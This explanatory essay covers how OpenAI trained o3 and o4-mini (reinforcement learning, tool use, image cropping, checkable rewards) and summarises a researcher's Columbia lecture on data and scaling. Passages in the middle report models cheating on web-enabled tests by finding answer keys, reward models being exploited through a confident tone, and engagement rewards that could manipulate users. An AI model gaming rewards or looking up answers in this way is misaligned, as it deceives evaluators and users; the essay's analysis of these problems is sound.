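While developing o3, OpenAI increased the compute for both reinforcement learning and the model's reasoning during use about tenfold. Performance was still improving at the end of both increases. OpenAI compares this with pre-training, where more compute had long brought better results. It doesn't give the starting amount, which was presumably o1's, and it makes the claim only about o3, so the smaller o4-mini may have been trained differently. A tenfold increase is easier from a small base. If reinforcement learning had previously used 1% as much compute as pre-training, it would now use 10%.

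Longer reasoning lets a model check its work or try another approach, but it makes answers slower and more expensive. OpenAI reports that o3 also beat o1 in ChatGPT at the same cost and latency, so longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement.

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools such as web search and Python programs. When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, the model can look up utility data, write a program to make a forecast, and search again if it needs more data. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model how to run a search, but it is less good at teaching when to run one, because that depends on what the model has already learned, which the person writing the example can't see. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to search in situations where searching has led to better answers.

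OpenAI rebuilt the models' safety training data, adding new requests they should refuse on subjects such as biological threats and malware. It also used a separate reasoning model to monitor conversations for biological risks. In a test with human red teamers, this monitor flagged about 99% of the conversations. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless conversations the monitor would flag.

### Reading a photograph

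OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes the main multimodal advance in o3 and o4-mini. The models can crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning. They call an ordinary image-processing tool to make the change, then interpret the new picture themselves, without a separate specialised vision model.

In an example from OpenAI's *Thinking with images*, a user uploads a photo of a notebook and asks what is written on it. o3 reasons for 20 seconds. It finds that the text is upside down, rotates the picture, crops the lower part and turns the crop the right way up. It then answers that the note reads "4th February – finish roadmap."

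OpenAI says the models can also interpret a blurry photo of a whiteboard, but it doesn't list the steps. To see what they might be, suppose a student photographs the board from the back of a classroom and asks for the value of x. One corner of the board has two lines of algebra, 3x + 7 = 25 and 3x = 18, with the 7 smudged.

1. The model receives the whole photo. It can tell that there are two lines of writing in the corner but can't make out the digits.
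2. It writes a command to crop and enlarge the corner. The tool returns a new picture, which becomes part of the model's input.
3. The writing slopes, so the model rotates the crop by a few degrees.
4. It can now read the second line, but the smudged digit in the first could be a 1 or a 7.
5. It subtracts 18 from 25 and concludes that the digit is a 7.
6. It divides 18 by 3 and answers that x is 6.

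Cropping helps because models usually process large photos at reduced resolution, so a cropped corner keeps more of its original detail. It can't restore detail that the camera never captured. For real blur, the model has to infer what is missing, as in step 5, and it can be wrong. If the digit was actually a 1 and the teacher made a mistake in the second line, the right answer would be 8, and the model would have corrected the wrong line.

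OpenAI acknowledges that the models still make basic perception errors and may take different approaches on different attempts, some of which lead to a wrong answer. They also sometimes make far more changes to an image than necessary. Even so, they scored 95.7% on V*, a visual search benchmark that OpenAI considered largely solved. OpenAI no longer offers either model in ChatGPT.

The announcement has its own list of just over 80 contributors, including Bi. This links him to multimodal reasoning slightly more closely than the main list of nearly 400 does, although the shorter list also includes Sam Altman and gives no roles. It also includes Alexander Kirillov, who led multimodal post-training for GPT-4o but is missing from the main o3 and o4-mini list. Kirillov was therefore still contributing after GPT-4o, which makes it less likely that Bi took over leading multimodal post-training because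 Kirillov had left. They may have held different positions at the same time.

### Answers that a program can check

OpenAI doesn't say how it rewarded the two models' answers. For mathematics and code, developers of reasoning models commonly use rewards that a program can calculate. In the whiteboard example, the program would compare the final answer with 6 and give a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't.

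Suppose the model tries the problem eight times and gets it right twice, for an average reward of 0.25. A common method judges each attempt against that average:

advantage = reward − average reward

The two correct attempts each have an advantage of 0.75, and the six wrong ones each have −0.25. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts, including the decision to crop, more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

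Preference-based methods such as RLHF use a reward model's score instead of an answer key. This works for almost any request, including a letter of condolence, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, for example by adopting a confident tone, which wouldn't affect a program that checks whether the answer is 6.

Checkable rewards have weaknesses too. A model can reach the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer also does little to encourage brevity, which may help explain the needless image edits.

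A model can also find the answer instead of working it out. When OpenAI tested the models with web access, it blocked sites they had previously used to cheat, had another model check every attempt for suspicious behaviour, and marked suspicious attempts as wrong. These were tests, but a model rewarded for cheating like this during training would learn to look for answer keys.

Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are easy to check because each is a whole number from 0 to 999. With access to Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 exam. OpenAI noted that access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and warned against comparing this result with those of models that had no tools.

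A program can check some parts of a spoken conversation, for example by transcribing a reply to see whether a sum is right, or testing whether the voice matches the preset. But if a user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, there is no single correct reply to check against, because one person would want the model to ask what was wrong and another would want it to change the subject. The right tone also depends on what the user and the model have already said to each other.

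Developers could reward a voice model for how long people keep talking, but it might learn to hold their attention whether or not that was good for them. Such a reward would be a bad idea for a voice that some users already treat as a friend. Reinforcement learning for voice therefore probably has to rely more on human preferences, or on another model's judgement, than it does for mathematics. This makes it harder to scale up, because people have to listen to recordings, while a program can quickly check millions of sums. A longer training run also gives the model more chances to exploit a flawed reward model.

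### Bi's lecture at Columbia

Bi's lecture on 12 June 2025 was called "Advancing the Frontier of Silicon Intelligence: the Past, Open Problems, and the Future". Grant Currin wrote the fullest published summary, which Columbia Engineering posted two weeks later with a link to a recording. The summary quotes only a few sentences from the hour-long talk, so it may leave out definitions and qualifications that Bi gave.

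According to Columbia Engineering, Bi began with Alan Turing's idea of simulating an infant's brain and educating it. He described machine learning similarly, as building a system with few human assumptions and letting it learn from data. He said neural networks, given enough data, had overtaken algorithms that engineers had spent decades designing by hand. He called the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, the most important architecture of the past decade, and praised it for using data efficiently and scaling well.

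The history mostly supports him, but a network with fewer built-in assumptions has to learn more from its data. Transformers for image recognition, for example, needed larger training sets than older designs before they outperformed them, so the praise for data efficiency is debatable. Post-training also reintroduces a lot of human judgement. People at OpenAI chose GPT-4o's voices and decided what it should say about a speaker's accent.

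Bi then discussed why models still fell short of artificial general intelligence, which he described as the ability to generalise across domains, adapt to new tasks and interact with environments. He said that "the scaling laws aren't failing, the data is," and argued that scale alone would not be enough.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how a model improves as developers make it larger or train it on more data. In a well-known version from 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used

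loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking, however large N becomes, so progress would slow even though the formula was still correct. This is probably part of what Bi meant, but he asked for "fundamentally better data", and the formula doesn't account for differences in quality between tokens.

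OpenAI has since published the pre-training losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as support for the view that pre-training has not plateaued.

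So Bi was speaking during a slow period that ended about eight months later. The acceleration that followed rules out a lasting barrier, at least for code, but he hadn't claimed there was one. If better data caused the acceleration, it supports his view, but the loss curve alone can't separate the effects of data, compute and better algorithms.

### What Bi thought was needed

Bi wanted "utility-aligned data" in particular, a phrase the summary doesn't define. The simplest reading is data chosen because it helps with tasks people care about, such as a careful solution to an engineering problem instead of another average web page. He may also have meant records of attempts and whether they worked, which reinforcement learning produces and which would fit his stated focus at OpenAI. The first reading calls for selecting and writing better data, and the second for building tasks that a program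 or a person can score. "Aligned" could also refer to human values, as it does in AI safety, but nothing else in the summary suggests that.

He also wanted more efficient learning algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability. Using that scale, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at 16 to 60, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute.

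Both estimates are about compute, however, and according to IQ.wiki's short account of the lecture, Bi was concerned with data efficiency. A model can take less compute to train without needing fewer examples. Some of the saving may also come from better data, which these estimates don't separate from better algorithms.

Finally, Bi wanted models that search, explore and form new hypotheses, and he mentioned "curiosity-driven exploration". In reinforcement learning, this usually means an extra reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, an ordinary reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but a curiosity reward still encourages it to try something new. However, the new thing may not be useful, and a model can collect this reward by seeking out random noise, which it can never learn to predict.

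Some evidence supports his emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing isn't exact, since OpenAI didn't release a preview of o1 until that September. Pachocki gives most of the credit to pre-training and argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces. This is compatible with Bi's view, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

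The o3 results also fit Bi's emphasis, but they show that more compute still improved performance. The extra compute went into reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own training data by attempting problems. This partly addresses a shortage of good data, and it works best where a program can check the results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource. Both can be true, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a forecasting model in which spending on compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. If this is right, Bi's "more efficient learning algorithms" will depend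 partly on scale.

Neither written account of the lecture mentions voice, and no other public remarks by Bi on multimodal training, alignment or safety have turned up.
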